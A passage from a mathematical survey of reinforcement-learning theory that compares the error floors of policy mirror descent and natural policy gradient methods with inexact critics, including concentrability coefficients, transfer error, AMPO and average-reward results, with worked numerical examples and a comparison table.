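J^π′ − J^π = Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q^π(s,a),

where d^π′ is the stationary distribution of π′, the long-run share of time in each state. Without a factor of 1/(1−γ), the floor is χA + B, where χ is the counterpart of ϑ for stationary distributions. For errors of at most ε, it is 2(χ+1)ε. With χ = 10 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.22 out of a maximum average reward of 1, the same proportion as 2.2 out of 10.

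In place of a discount, Arda and Eryilmaz assume ergodicity, meaning that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The state distribution then approaches the stationary one geometrically, which keeps Q^π finite. The assumption also implies that the smallest stationary probability over all states and policies, d_min, is positive, so χ is at most 1/d_min.

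The start distribution no longer limits the ratio, because a stationary distribution does not depend on where the runs started. Suppose there are two states, x and y, and one action targets each. An action leads to its target with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 the next state is x or y with equal probability. A policy that always chooses the action targeting x spends 0.005 of its time in y, and one that always chooses the action targeting y spends 0.995 there. If the second policy is optimal, the ratio is 0.995/0.005 = 199 for every start distribution. With γ = 0.9 and uniform starts, the discounted ratio could not exceed 20.

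The growth rule requires the step size to increase by a factor of at least χ/(χ−1) each time. Doubling it satisfies the rule for every χ of at least 2, so the user does not need to know χ. According to Arda and Eryilmaz, an earlier result by Sun and colleagues for exact critics and Euclidean distance required a factor of χ²/(χ−1), where χ is the worst ratio over all policies. For χ = 10, the earlier factor is 11.1 and the new one is 1.11.

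A worst-case χ may describe only the first few policies. The asymptotic result of Arda and Eryilmaz uses χ_∞, the largest ratio that keeps recurring as the run goes on. If the step sizes grow ever faster, so that η_k/η_{k−1} tends to infinity, then

limsup Δ_k ≤ χ_∞A + B.

For any ζ > 0, the ratio eventually stays below χ_∞ + ζ, and the proof applies the same recursion from that point. The part of the gap above (χ_∞+ζ)A + B then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(χ_∞+ζ) per iteration. With A = B = 0.001, the floor for χ = 199 is 0.2, but it is 0.003 if the ratio eventually stays near 2. With an exact critic, if the policies converge to an optimal one, χ_∞ = 1 and convergence is superlinear. This is not guaranteed with an inexact critic, because the policies may keep changing or settle on a suboptimal policy.

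The rate 1 − 1/χ cannot be improved in general. Arda and Eryilmaz take the chain that Johnson and colleagues used for their lower bound and restart it in a random state with probability 1/χ at each step. The restarts act like a discount factor of 1 − 1/χ. For any fixed number of iterations, some chain of this kind keeps the gap above half of (1 − 1/χ)^k Δ_0 at every iteration k up to that number, even with an exact critic and any choice of step sizes.

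Without ergodicity, the long-run average reward can jump when an action's probability reaches zero, because part of the state space may become unreachable. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) therefore keeps every action's probability above a minimum α. One update can then lower the objective by at most 2B_αε, where the constant B_α replaces 1/(1−γ). The method converges to the best policy that satisfies this minimum, which may be worse than the optimal policy.

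### A floor that remains when the critic is exact

*Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant, 2023) had already bounded the error of approximate policy iteration for average rewards. The bound for discounted rewards doesn't help here, because multiplying it by 1−γ to convert total into average reward still leaves 2ε/(1−γ), which tends to infinity as γ approaches 1.

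They obtain a contraction from the smallest stationary probability p. For any value estimate h, consider how much one step of the optimal Bellman operator raises h in each state. The optimal average reward J* lies between the smallest and the largest of these increases. After the next evaluation, the increase in every state is at least the old average under the new policy's stationary distribution, minus the errors. That average gives a weight of at least p to the largest increase, which is at least J*. The distance from J* down to the smallest increase therefore shrinks by 1−p per iteration. If the greedy-step error is at most ε′ and the critic's error at most δ, the floor is

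[(1+p)ε′ + 2δ]/p.

With exact greedy steps, this is 2δ/p. In the worst case, χ = 1/p, Arda and Eryilmaz's floor is 2δ/p + 2δ, so the two nearly agree. Their floor is much lower if the actual ratio is far below 1/p.

The difference is larger for mirror descent with a fixed step size η. Murthy and colleagues treat each update as a greedy step with an error, which they bound by log(1/ω)/η, where ω is the smallest probability that any of the policies gives to the best action in a state. The resulting floor contains the term

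(1+p)/(pη) · log(1/ω).

This term does not involve the critic's error, so it remains when the critic is exact. For p = 0.05, ω = 0.5 and η = 10, it is 1.46, which exceeds the largest possible average reward.

The three-point inequality shows where the term comes from. Measured by the critic, the new policy falls short of the greedy one by at most

[KL(greedy ‖ π_k) − KL(greedy ‖ π_{k+1})]/η.

Dropping the second divergence leaves a term of at most log(1/ω)/η. This is harmless for a single update, but the proof adds the same amount at every iteration, and the recursion turns it into a floor. The proof with A and B keeps the second divergence and compares with π*, which is fixed throughout the run. The second divergence at each iteration therefore cancels the first divergence at the next, and all the iterations together contribute at most D_0/η. Under constant steps, this contribution to the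 average gap vanishes as 1/K.

Murthy and colleagues note that a large η makes the term arbitrarily small but may increase the critic's error, because it changes how fast the policies mix. For this algorithm, p is the smallest long-run frequency of any state-action pair, so it falls as the policy becomes more deterministic, and the term grows. In a problem with one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, η = 1 and a uniform initial policy, exact mirror descent has a gap of 0.000045 after ten updates. By then p is also 0.000045, which puts the term in the thousands.

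Johnson and colleagues describe a similar floor in Bhandari and Russo's bound for NPG with an exact critic, and that floor also shrinks as the step size grows. Increasing the step size over the iterations would remove the term from Murthy and colleagues' analysis too, if p stays bounded away from zero, because their general bound allows a different greedy-step error at each iteration and gives older errors geometrically less weight.

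## Turning a regression loss into a floor

The critic's error e_k(s,a) = Q̂_k(s,a) − Q_k(s,a) enters the floor (ϑA + B)/(1−γ) through averages over state-action pairs. Write dπ for the distribution that gives the pair (s,a) the probability d(s)π(a|s). Multiplying out the differences of probabilities in A and B leaves averages of e_k under four such distributions:

- d_{k+1}π_{k+1} and d_{k+1}π_k, in A
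- d*π* and d*π_k, in B

The regression instead controls the mean squared error under μ_k, the distribution of its own data. The learner cannot sample from any of the four distributions while fitting the critic, because π_{k+1} does not exist until the fit is finished and d* belongs to an unknown policy. Every proof therefore needs an inequality that bounds these averages by an error the regression can control.

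### A bound on the largest error

If the critic's error never exceeds ε, the bound of 2ε on A and B holds under every distribution, so it needs no coefficient. Lan and Xiao both assume such a critic when they analyze tabular PMD with estimated values.

The assumption is hard to satisfy. Yuan and colleagues point out that an algorithm must sample every state-action pair to meet it, so the data it needs grows with the number of pairs, while a regression on m features needs an amount that depends on m. With features, a single badly represented state can also keep ε large however much data there is, even if the policy almost never visits that state.

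The most complete result of this kind comes from Chen and Maguluri (2022), in *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They treat NPG as policy iteration with an imperfect greedy step. Let a(k) be the largest difference between Q* and Q_k. Their recursion resembles that of Johnson and colleagues for inexact critics:

a(k+1) ≤ γa(k) + (2γε + c_k)/(1−γ),

where c_k bounds the loss, discounted by one step, from updating less than greedily. The shortfall from the greedy choice is again at most log(1/p)/η, where p is the current probability of the critic's favourite action. If p_k is the smallest such probability over all states, the step size

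η_k ≥ log(1/p_k)/γ^(2k−1)

keeps c_k below γ^(2k), which shrinks fast enough to leave no floor of its own. The gap of the last policy then falls at rate γ to 2γε/(1−γ)². This is the floor of approximate policy iteration for errors in Q. The extra factor γ appears because the gap is in action-values, so the policy's mistakes begin one step later.

The step size adapts to the current policy, and computing p_k exactly would take a pass over all states. The same analysis covers the softmax update π_{k+1} ∝ exp(η_kQ̂_k), which does not use the old policy. It needs only η_k ≥ log|A|/γ^(2k−1), or 140 for ten actions, γ = 0.9 and k = 20. With steps of at least γβ log(1/p_k) for a constant β, a term 2γ/(β(1−γ)²) remains. (The theorem for the full algorithm has β in the numerator, which must be a slip, since larger steps bring the update closer to greedy.)

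### Learning the critic from another policy's data

Chen and Maguluri fit their critic to one long run of a fixed behaviour policy π_b, so the method can reuse old data. The critic learns by temporal differences (TD), which means that it moves each estimate towards the observed reward plus its own estimate of what follows. TD can diverge when it combines linear features with another policy's data. Their remedy is to add up n rewards before relying on the critic's own estimate, with n large enough that

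γ^n < √p_min,

where p_min is the share of the rarest state-action pair in the data. For p_min = 0.0001, n must be at least 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Their floor contains no concentrability coefficient, but poor coverage makes the critic harder to learn.

The critic also has to correct for the difference between the two policies by multiplying up to n probability ratios π_k(a|s)/π_b(a|s). Suppose there are two actions, π_b picks each half the time, and π_k is nearly greedy. The ratio for the preferred action is then close to 2, and the bound on the number of samples contains the square of (2γ)^n. For γ = 0.9 and n = 44, (2γ)^n is 170 billion before squaring. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the floor grows as 1/ε², up to logarithms, multiplied by this squared factor.

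Replacing each ratio by λ · ratio + (1 − λ) reduces the variance but pulls the critic towards the values of π_b. This bias adds a term to the floor:

2γ²/(1−γ)⁴ · (1−λ) · max_{k,s} Σ_a |π_k(a|s) − π_b(a|s)|.

Keeping γ times the ratio at or below 1 requires λ = 1/9 in the example, which makes the term 14,400, while the maximum value is 10. A variant that clips the ratios from above and below has the same trade-off. Chen and Maguluri take this as a reason to prefer soft policies to greedy ones, but the growing step sizes that give the linear rate make the policy greedier over time. Their result is therefore most useful when π_b is already close to the policies the algorithm will produce.

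The remaining approximation error in their theorem is the largest error over all state-action pairs and all policies, including policies the algorithm never reaches.

### Mean squared error and the coefficient C

Let h be any of the four distributions. Multiply and divide by μ_k, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|Σ h e_k| = |Σ μ_k · (h/μ_k) · e_k| ≤ √(Σ μ_k(h/μ_k)²) · √(Σ μ_k e_k²).

The last factor is the root mean squared error of the regression. The one before it is √C, where

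C = Σ μ_k(s,a) · [h(s,a)/μ_k(s,a)]²

is the second moment of the density ratio. The ratio averages to 1 under μ_k, so C equals 1 plus its variance, and C = 1 only if h and μ_k coincide. As in the refined bounds for policy iteration, a large ratio on a few unimportant pairs does little harm.

Yuan and colleagues assume that one number C covers all four distributions at every iteration of Q-NPG. Then A and B are each at most 2√C(√ε_stat + √ε_approx), and the floor is

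2√C(ϑ+1)(√ε_stat + √ε_approx)/(1−γ).

The proof bounds the statistical and approximation errors separately, which gives √ε_stat + √ε_approx. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the total error would instead give √(ε_stat + ε_approx), which is smaller by a factor of up to √2.

For NPG, C needs to cover only d_{k+1}π_{k+1} and d*π*. NPG fits the advantage with centred features. The advantage and the features both average to zero under π_k in every state, so the regression error does too, and the two averages that involve π_k vanish. This removes the factor 2 from the floor, although ε_stat and ε_approx now refer to the advantage regression.

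Bounding the four averages separately also stops errors common to all actions in a state from cancelling. Without centring, a harmless constant error therefore enters the Q-NPG bound in full.

### Why the start distribution keeps C finite

Starting the fitting runs from a chosen state-action distribution ν guarantees μ_k(s,a) ≥ (1−γ)ν(s,a) for every policy. If ν_min is the smallest probability under ν, then

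C = Σ h · (h/μ_k) ≤ max h/μ_k ≤ 1/((1−γ)ν_min).

Yuan and colleagues state this bound for √C rather than C, which is weaker. With 10,000 pairs, a uniform ν and γ = 0.99, the argument above gives √C ≤ 1,000, while their bound gives √C ≤ 1,000,000.

The guarantee requires no knowledge of the policies. By contrast, the corresponding coefficient of Cayci and colleagues compares distributions with the current policy's visitation distribution, and it can be infinite if that policy never visits some state-action pair.

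Even the tighter bound is usually far too large. It holds with equality only if h puts all its probability on the pair that ν covers least, and the fitting runs never return to that pair after their first step. In practice h is spread out, and a reasonable policy visits the important pairs many times per run. Yuan and colleagues expect C to approach 1 as the policies converge to π*. But μ_k depends on ν even when the policy is optimal, so the limit is exactly 1 only if runs started from ν end up visiting the same pairs as runs started from ρ.

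### Treating the two errors differently

C multiplies both the statistical error and the approximation error, but the two behave differently when the distribution changes. The statistical error is the difference between two linear functions, (w − w*)·φ(s,a), where w* is the best fit under μ_k. It has only m degrees of freedom, so a small error on data that cover every feature direction implies a small error everywhere. The approximation error Q_k − w*·φ can have any shape and concentrate in states that the data barely cover.

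Agarwal and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction. Their reference distribution takes the state from d* and the action uniformly at random. For the statistical part, they use the relative condition number

κ = max_w Σ d*(s)/|A| · (w·φ(s,a))² / Σ ν(s,a)(w·φ(s,a))²,

with both sums over all state-action pairs. It is the largest factor by which the mean square of a linear function can grow between ν and the reference distribution. Setting u = w − w*, the steps are:

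1. Under the reference distribution, the mean square of u·φ is at most κ times its mean square under ν.
2. Since μ_k ≥ (1−γ)ν, the mean square under ν is at most 1/(1−γ) times that under μ_k.
3. The mean square under μ_k is at most the excess loss L(w) − L(w*), because w* minimises the loss and the cross term cannot be negative. The expected excess loss is at most ε_stat.

The result is κε_stat/(1−γ), with no density ratio between states.

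The approximation part has no such linear structure, so Agarwal and colleagues assume a bound on the transfer error ε_bias, which is the mean squared error of w*·φ under the reference distribution. This distribution stays the same throughout the run, but the fit w* depends on μ_k, which changes with every policy. ε_bias is therefore not the best error that the features could achieve under d*, and it changes with ν.

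Sampling actions uniformly introduces a factor of √|A|. B contains averages over d*π* and d*π_k, and neither π* nor π_k is uniform. Under any policy π, an action's probability is at most 1, which is |A| times its probability under the uniform distribution. The mean squared error under d*π is therefore at most |A| times that under the reference distribution. Taking the square root gives √|A|, which is 10 for 100 actions.

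NPG avoids this factor because only the average over d*π* remains in B, so the reference distribution can use the actions of π*. However, the centred features depend on the current policy, and κ has to stay bounded throughout the run. For Q-NPG, κ is fixed and depends only on the features, ν and d*.

The floor of Agarwal and colleagues for Q-NPG is

2√|A|/(1−γ) · [√(κε_stat/(1−γ)) + √ε_bias].

Their proof, with its 1/√k rate, never measures the progress of a step, so it needs only averages under d*. The linear rate requires A as well, and A involves the visits of the next policy. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a coefficient for the states alone,

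C_ρ ≥ Σ_s d*(s) · [d_k(s)/d*(s)]², for all k,

and the floor becomes

2√|A|(ϑ√C_ρ + 1)/(1−γ) · [√(κε_stat/(1−γ)) + √ε_bias].

The density ratio in C_ρ has d* in the denominator, so it is large when the algorithm visits states that the comparison policy rarely or never visits. In the earlier problem with 1,000 rooms, the optimal policy enters one room and a uniform initial policy enters them all. If every run begins in the start state, C_ρ is infinite from the first iteration. If the start distribution ρ covers every state, C_ρ is finite by the same argument that bounded C. Alfano and Rebeschini have a better coefficient here, but their condition number must bound a ratio that changes with the iterates.

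### Transfer error and approximation error

Applied to the best fit, the density-ratio inequality gives

ε_bias ≤ 1/(1−γ) · max [d*(s)/(|A|ν(s,a))] · ε_approx.

If ν covers everything that d* visits, a small approximation error therefore implies a small transfer error, but the transfer error can be small even when the approximation error is large. For example, if the features have separate weights for the states that the comparison policy visits and fit all action-values there exactly, then ε_bias is zero, however bad the fit is in other states. A small transfer error is therefore the weaker assumption, but the learner cannot check it from the regression loss without samples from d*, which it does not have.

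The approximation error is exactly zero in two standard cases. In a tabular problem, every pair has its own weight. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in known features:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·v and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·u(s′).

Substituting these into Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)V^π(s′) gives

Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·[v + γ Σ_s′ u(s′)V^π(s′)],

so every policy's action-values are linear in φ.

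If κ is finite, the transfer error is then zero too. The predictions from the best fit and the true weights have a mean squared difference of zero under the fitting distribution ν, and a finite κ makes that difference zero under the reference distribution as well. Only the statistical part of the floor remains, and more data can remove it. If the rewards and transitions are only approximately linear, Agarwal and colleagues still obtain a guarantee, which depends on an average error instead of a worst-case one.

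### Choosing ν so that κ is at most the number of features

There is always a ν for which κ ≤ m, even with infinitely many states, provided that the set of feature vectors is closed and bounded. Agarwal and colleagues take the smallest ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that contains all the feature vectors, and place ν on points where it touches them. At most m² pairs are needed. Let Σ_ν be the second-moment matrix of the features under ν. The geometry of the ellipsoid ensures that

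φ(s,a)ᵀ Σ_ν⁻¹ φ(s,a) ≤ m for every pair.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, (w·φ)² ≤ (wᵀΣ_νw)(φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ) ≤ m · wᵀΣ_νw for every w. Averaging the left side over the reference distribution gives κ ≤ m.

The argument does not use the transition probabilities or d*, so the same ν works for every comparison policy. But finding the ellipsoid requires knowing all the feature vectors, and the method also requires starting a run at any chosen pair, which usually means having a simulator. For an arbitrary ν and features of length at most b, a simpler bound is κ ≤ b²/σ, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν.

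The advantage of κ over a density ratio comes from having far fewer features than pairs. With one indicator feature per pair, m is the number of pairs and κ is the largest ratio of the reference distribution to ν, so κ offers no advantage.

### An example with three start distributions

This example reuses the problem with states x and y, where "left" leads to x and "right" leads to y. Runs start in x, γ = 0.9, and the features are one indicator per action. The current policy goes right with probability 0.01, and the comparison policy always goes right. The table gives the coefficients and errors of the exact best fit for three choices of ν. C is the value for h = d*π*, and the last three rows concern the critic's average error under d*π*, one of the two averages in B.

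| | All four pairs equally likely | Always x, both actions equally likely | Always x, actions from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32 | 1,526 | 9,001 |
| κ | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| ε_approx | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.0023 |
| ε_bias | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Bound √(Cε_approx) | 1.02 | 4.44 | 4.55 |
| Bound √(\|A\|ε_bias) | 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Actual average error | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The last column has the lowest regression loss and the worst critic. In its data, the action "right" appears in state y with probability 0.00009, while the comparison policy takes it there 90% of the time. Starting from all four pairs raises the loss by a factor of 14 but roughly halves the error that matters.

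The middle column has κ = 1 although no run starts in y, because the features do not distinguish the states and κ therefore depends only on how often each action occurs. A start distribution chosen to make κ small thus limits the effect of noise in the weights but does not reduce the misfit in y. Giving each state-action pair its own feature would remove the misfit and bring ε_bias to zero, but κ would then rise to 1.8 with the uniform ν and become infinite with either of the other two.

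For uniform ν, the bound 1/((1−γ)ν_min) on C is 40. The actual value, 32, is close to this because the current policy almost never returns to the pair that matters. Once the current policy always goes right, C drops to 1.06, but the bound is still 40.

The choice of ν also affects how much data the regression needs. Yuan and colleagues bound the error of stochastic gradient descent after N samples by

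√ε_stat ≤ 2/((1−γ)²√N) · [(b²/σ)(√(2m) + 1) + (1−γ)√(2m)].

By this formula, guaranteeing √ε_stat ≤ 0.1 requires about 150 million samples for the first two choices of ν, where σ = 0.5, and 360 billion for the last, where σ = 0.01. These numbers are impractically large for a problem with four state-action pairs, so the formula is better for comparing start distributions than for planning an experiment. The earlier analysis by Agarwal and colleagues assumed that the sampled gradients are bounded, but a run has no maximum length, so the sum of its rewards can be arbitrarily large. Yuan and colleagues repair this gap by showing that a bound on the sum's mean square is enough.

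### Networks: the regression in AMPO

With a neural policy, one can keep the linear regression by using the gradient of the network f_θ as the feature vector. The features and κ then change at every iteration. Alfano and colleagues' Approximate Mirror Policy Optimization (AMPO) instead fits the network itself.

A log-linear policy can absorb a new critic by adding weights, because the sum of two linear functions is linear. The sum of two networks generally does not fit into a network of the same size. AMPO therefore trains a network at each iteration to represent the old policy and the new action-values together. If h now denotes the mirror map, the network f_{k+1} minimises the mean squared difference from

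Q_k(s,a) + ∇h(π_k)(s,a)/η_k,

over pairs from a distribution v_k. The new policy in each state is the projection of the network's output, multiplied by η_k, onto valid probabilities. For a large class of mirror maps, the projection takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of actions.

With a KL penalty, the projection is a softmax, π_{k+1} ∝ exp(η_kf_{k+1}). The gradient of the mirror map is log π_k + 1, which equals η_{k−1}f_k up to a constant in each state, so the network can fit

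Q_k + (η_{k−1}/η_k)f_k.

If the fit is exact, this is the multiplicative update of NPG. With the Euclidean distance, the target is Q_k + π_k/η_k.

The proof rests on a simple substitution. Define the implied critic as Q̂_k = f_{k+1} − ∇h(π_k)/η_k. The projection step is then exactly a PMD update with Q̂_k, so the three-point inequality holds and the terms A and B appear as before. The regression loss is the mean squared error of the implied critic. Alfano and colleagues make three assumptions:

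- This loss is at most ε in expectation at every iteration.
- A number C_v bounds the second moment of the density ratio to v_k for the same four distributions as in Q-NPG.
- The ratio d*(s)/d_k(s) never exceeds ϑ.

The user may choose v_k freely, so the data can come from a replay buffer, a store of transitions from earlier policies. If the step size grows by at least ϑ/(ϑ−1) per iteration, then

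V*(ρ) − E[V_k(ρ)] ≤ 1/(1−γ) · (1 − 1/ϑ)^k · [1 + D_0/(η_0(ϑ−1))] + 2(ϑ+1)√(C_vε)/(1−γ).

If the step sizes are only required not to decrease, the average gap has the same floor, and the rest of the bound shrinks as 1/k. A single update can lower the expected value by at most 2√(C_vε)/(1−γ).

In the theorem, ε depends entirely on the regression. It includes the error from limited data, the misfit of the best network, and the additional error if training does not find that network. Alfano and colleagues remark that for large steps ε measures how well the network approximates Q_k. This is true for the Euclidean distance, where the second part of the target is at most 1/η_k. With a KL penalty and steps that grow by a constant factor, the second part does not vanish. If the steps grow by 1/γ at γ = 0.9, the target is Q_k + 0.9f_k, which can reach 100 even though no action-value exceeds 10. If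 they grow by 1/0.99, the slowest rate allowed for ϑ = 100, the target can reach 1,000. If they double each iteration, it stays below 20. Slower growth therefore makes the network's task harder, because ε is an absolute error.

For one case, Alfano and colleagues do bound the regression error. The network has a single, sufficiently wide hidden layer with ReLU activations (which replace negative inputs by zero), and stochastic gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. To come within δ of the optimum with high probability, AMPO then needs on the order of

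C_v²ϑ⁵/(δ⁴(1−γ)⁶)

samples, up to logarithms and possibly a further power of 1/δ. Halving δ multiplies this number by 16, compared with 4 for the log-linear result of Yuan and colleagues. The bound applies only to values of δ above a fixed error floor, which more samples do not remove. It also takes v_k to be the current policy's own visits and so gives up the free choice of data. In the two-state example, these are the data in the last column of the table, and C_v² would be at least 81 million.

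Alfano and colleagues also ran AMPO with a constant step size on two classic control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot). AMPO was competitive with proximal policy optimization, and the mirror maps differed in speed and final performance. The mirror map does not appear explicitly in the theorem's floor, but it changes the function that the network has to fit, and therefore ε. This may explain part of the difference.

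## Comparing floors across theorems

For γ = 0.9 and four actions, a mean squared error of 0.0001 gives a floor of 0.4 in one Q-NPG theorem and 8.4 in another. The two theorems have different assumptions about the critic and different guarantees for the final policy, so comparing their floors first requires translating both into common terms.

### What to align

1. Check whether the theorem bounds the largest error or a mean squared error. If no error exceeds ε, the mean squared error is at most ε² under every distribution. In the other direction, a mean squared error of ε allows a largest error of √(ε/p), where p is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. With 400 equally likely pairs and a mean squared error of 0.0001, one error can be as large as 0.2, and the floor of policy iteration at γ = 0.9 is then 40 instead of 2.
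2. Check whether the symbol stands for a squared error or its root. Arda and Eryilmaz use root mean squares, so a squared error of 0.0001 has to enter their formula as 0.01. Inserting 0.0001 would make the floor 100 times too small.
3. Write down the distribution under which the theorem assumes a small error. Bounding ε_bias by ε_approx costs a factor of 1/(1−γ) times a density ratio, which is at least 10 at γ = 0.9. An ε_approx of 0.0001 therefore guarantees at best an ε_bias of 0.001.
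4. Use the same definition of ϑ, either the upper bound ϑ_ρ or the largest actual visitation ratio. A theorem with a linear rate may use the smaller number only if the step size grows fast enough for it.
5. Note which policy the guarantee covers. A bound on the last policy at every iteration also covers the average and the best, but not the other way round. To use a guarantee for the best policy, one has to evaluate all of them, whereas a bound on the average also holds for a policy drawn at random.
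6. Identify the comparison policy. If the theorem allows any policy, all its coefficients refer to the one chosen, and a slightly worse policy may give a better bound. Suppose an optimal policy has ϑ = 30 and a floor of 12.4, while a policy worth 1 less has ϑ = 10 and a floor of 4.4. The gap to the optimum is then at most 5.4.
7. If the objective includes an entropy bonus of strength λ, add the regularisation bias of up to λ log|A|/(1−γ). With four actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, that is 0.14.
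8. Count the horizon factors, including hidden ones. A floor of ϑ_ρ/(1−γ) contains at least two factors of 1/(1−γ), and √C may contribute another half. To compare with a floor for average rewards, divide the discounted floor by the maximum value, 1/(1−γ).

### The theorems side by side

Three of the entries below are theorems by Yuan and colleagues, all with the same form. If the first step size is at least (1−γ)D_0/γ and the steps grow by at least 1/γ per iteration, the expected gap of the last policy is at most

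2/(1−γ) · (1 − 1/ϑ_ρ)^k + floor.

Theorem 1 covers Q-NPG with a bounded transfer error. It also needs a finite κ and a finite C_ρ, the coefficient that compares the states the algorithm visits with those of the comparison policy. Theorem 3 covers Q-NPG with a bounded approximation error and a finite C, and Theorem 4 is its counterpart for NPG. The comparison policy can be any policy, inside or outside the log-linear class. (Their results for constant steps require an optimal one, because the proof drops a gap that has to be non-negative.)

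The table leaves out the statistical error and uses γ = 0.9 and |A| = 4. It assumes a squared error of 0.0001, or a largest error of 0.01 for theorems that bound the largest error instead. The mismatch coefficients ϑ and χ are 10, and C, C_ρ, and Arda and Eryilmaz's C₊ and C_* are all 4. In the entry for Cayci and colleagues, r is the largest ratio of the reference distribution to ν, and the table uses its smallest possible value, 1. The maximum value is 10, except for average rewards, where it is 1.

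| Theorem | Error assumed small | Floor | Value | Policy covered, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | Q, largest error ε | 2ε/(1−γ)² | 2.0 | all late policies, γ^k |
| Chen and Maguluri | Q, largest error ε | 2γε/(1−γ)² | 1.8 | last, γ^k |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Q-NPG | Q, under d* with uniform actions | 2√(\|A\|ε_bias)/(1−γ) | 0.4 | best, 1/√k |
| Cayci and colleagues, regularised Q-NPG | regularised Q, under the fitting data | 2√(\|A\|rε_approx)/(1−γ)^1.5 | 1.3 | best, log(k)/k |
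| Yuan and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Q, under d* with uniform actions | 2√\|A\|(ϑ√C_ρ + 1)√ε_bias/(1−γ) | 8.4 | last, (1 − 1/ϑ)^k |
| Yuan and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Q, under the fitting data | 2(ϑ+1)√(Cε_approx)/(1−γ) | 4.4 | last, (1 − 1/ϑ)^k |
| Yuan and colleagues, Theorem 4 | advantage, under the fitting data | (ϑ+1)√(Cε_approx)/(1−γ) | 2.2 | last, (1 − 1/ϑ)^k |
| Alfano and Rebeschini | Q, under d* and the next policy's states, uniform actions | 2(ϑ+1)√(\|A\|ε_bias)/(1−γ) | 4.4 | last, (1 − 1/ϑ)^k |
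| Alfano and colleagues, AMPO | network's regression target, under any chosen data | 2(ϑ+1)√(Cε)/(1−γ) | 4.4 | last, (1 − 1/ϑ)^k |
| Arda and Eryilmaz, linear critic | average-reward Q, under the current policy's data | 2(χ√C₊ + √C_*)√ε_approx | 0.44 out of 1 | last, (1 − 1/χ)^k |

AMPO's floor drops to 1.2 if the actual visitation ratio never exceeds 2. The proofs of the other linear rates also work with the actual ratio, so this improvement is not specific to AMPO. Using the actual ratio lowers the floors of Yuan and colleagues from 8.4, 4.4 and 2.2 to 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6. In each case, the step size then has to double at every iteration to keep the linear rate.

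The floors also scale differently with the horizon. At γ = 0.99, ϑ_ρ is at least 100, and Theorem 3 gives a floor of 404, about four times the maximum value of 100, compared with 44% of the maximum at γ = 0.9. The floor for policy iteration rises from 20% to 200% of the maximum. The floor of Agarwal and colleagues is 4% of the maximum at both values of γ, because it depends on the horizon only through the maximum value. If the regression guarantees only ε_approx, however, their floor has an additional factor of √(1/(1−γ)).

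### Why the numbers do not rank the theorems

Setting ε_bias and ε_approx to the same number compares the floors for two different critics. In the earlier example with states x and y, fitting the critic to runs that started in x with the current policy's actions gave an approximation error (ε_approx) of 0.0023 and a transfer error (ε_bias) of 0.55, 240 times as large. If the two shrank in proportion, an approximation error of 0.0001 would come with a transfer error of about 0.024, and the floor of Agarwal and colleagues would be 6.2 instead of 0.4. Theorem 3's floor would also rise, to at least 209, because C in that example is at least 9,001 instead of 4.

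The floors in Theorems 3 and 4 differ by a factor of 2 in the table, but they can differ by much more because Q-NPG (Theorem 3) fits Q and NPG (Theorem 4) fits the advantage. Suppose two equally common states share their features, and the true values of the two actions are 4 and 3 in one state and 6 and 5 in the other. The best fit to Q predicts 5 and 4 in both states, with a mean squared error of 1. The fit to the advantage is exact, since the first action is better by 1 in both states. If every iteration had these errors, Theorem 3 would give a floor of 440 and Theorem 4 a floor of zero.

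Centring cannot increase the error of the best fit if the actions in the data come from the current policy, because it subtracts the average error in each state, which cannot increase the mean square. This argument does not carry over exactly to fitting runs that start from ν, because their first action is drawn from ν rather than from the current policy.

Theorem 3 does not contain the number of actions, but C often does. If the fitting data contain all actions equally often in each state and the comparison policy is deterministic, then

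C ≥ |A| · Σ_s d*(s)²/μ(s) ≥ |A|,

where μ(s) is the share of state s in the data. With four actions, C = 4 is therefore the best case for such data, and it requires the data to match the comparison policy's state distribution exactly.

Yuan and colleagues leave open whether Theorem 1 or Theorem 3 is better. When ϑ is large and there is no statistical error, Theorem 1 gives the lower floor if |A|C_ρε_bias is below Cε_approx. Statistical error can change which floor is lower, because Theorem 1 multiplies ε_stat by about |A|C_ρκ/(1−γ) and Theorem 3 multiplies it by C. The first factor is 1,600 for κ = 10 and the other values in the table, so Theorem 3 is far better if C is 4. But with 10,000 state-action pairs and a uniform ν, C is only guaranteed to be at most 100,000, and at that value Theorem 1 is better.

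The table's discounted theorems for Q without an entropy bonus can all apply to the same critic if none of its estimates is off by more than 0.01. The basic PMD floor for such a critic is 2.2. The floors of 4.4 and 8.4 are higher because their theorems also cover critics that are accurate only on average.

### How the regret argument avoids ϑ

The floor of 0.4 comes from a proof that uses no measure of whether an update improved the policy. Agarwal and colleagues call its main step a regret lemma, a term from online learning theory, which compares a sequence of decisions with one fixed alternative. Here that alternative is the comparison policy.

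The proof assumes that no feature vector is longer than b and no fitted weight vector w_k is longer than W. The function log π_θ(a|s) then has curvature at most b² in θ, so a second-order expansion of the update θ ← θ + ηw_k gives

log[π_{k+1}(a|s)/π_k(a|s)] ≥ ηw_k·φ̄_k(s,a) − η²b²W²/2,

where φ̄_k are the centred features. Now average both sides over the states and actions of the comparison policy. The left side becomes D_k − D_{k+1}, the reduction in the divergence to that policy.

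On the right, w_k·φ̄_k is an estimate of the advantage. By the performance difference lemma, the true advantage averages to (1−γ)Δ_k. The estimation error under d* is exactly what B_k measures, so

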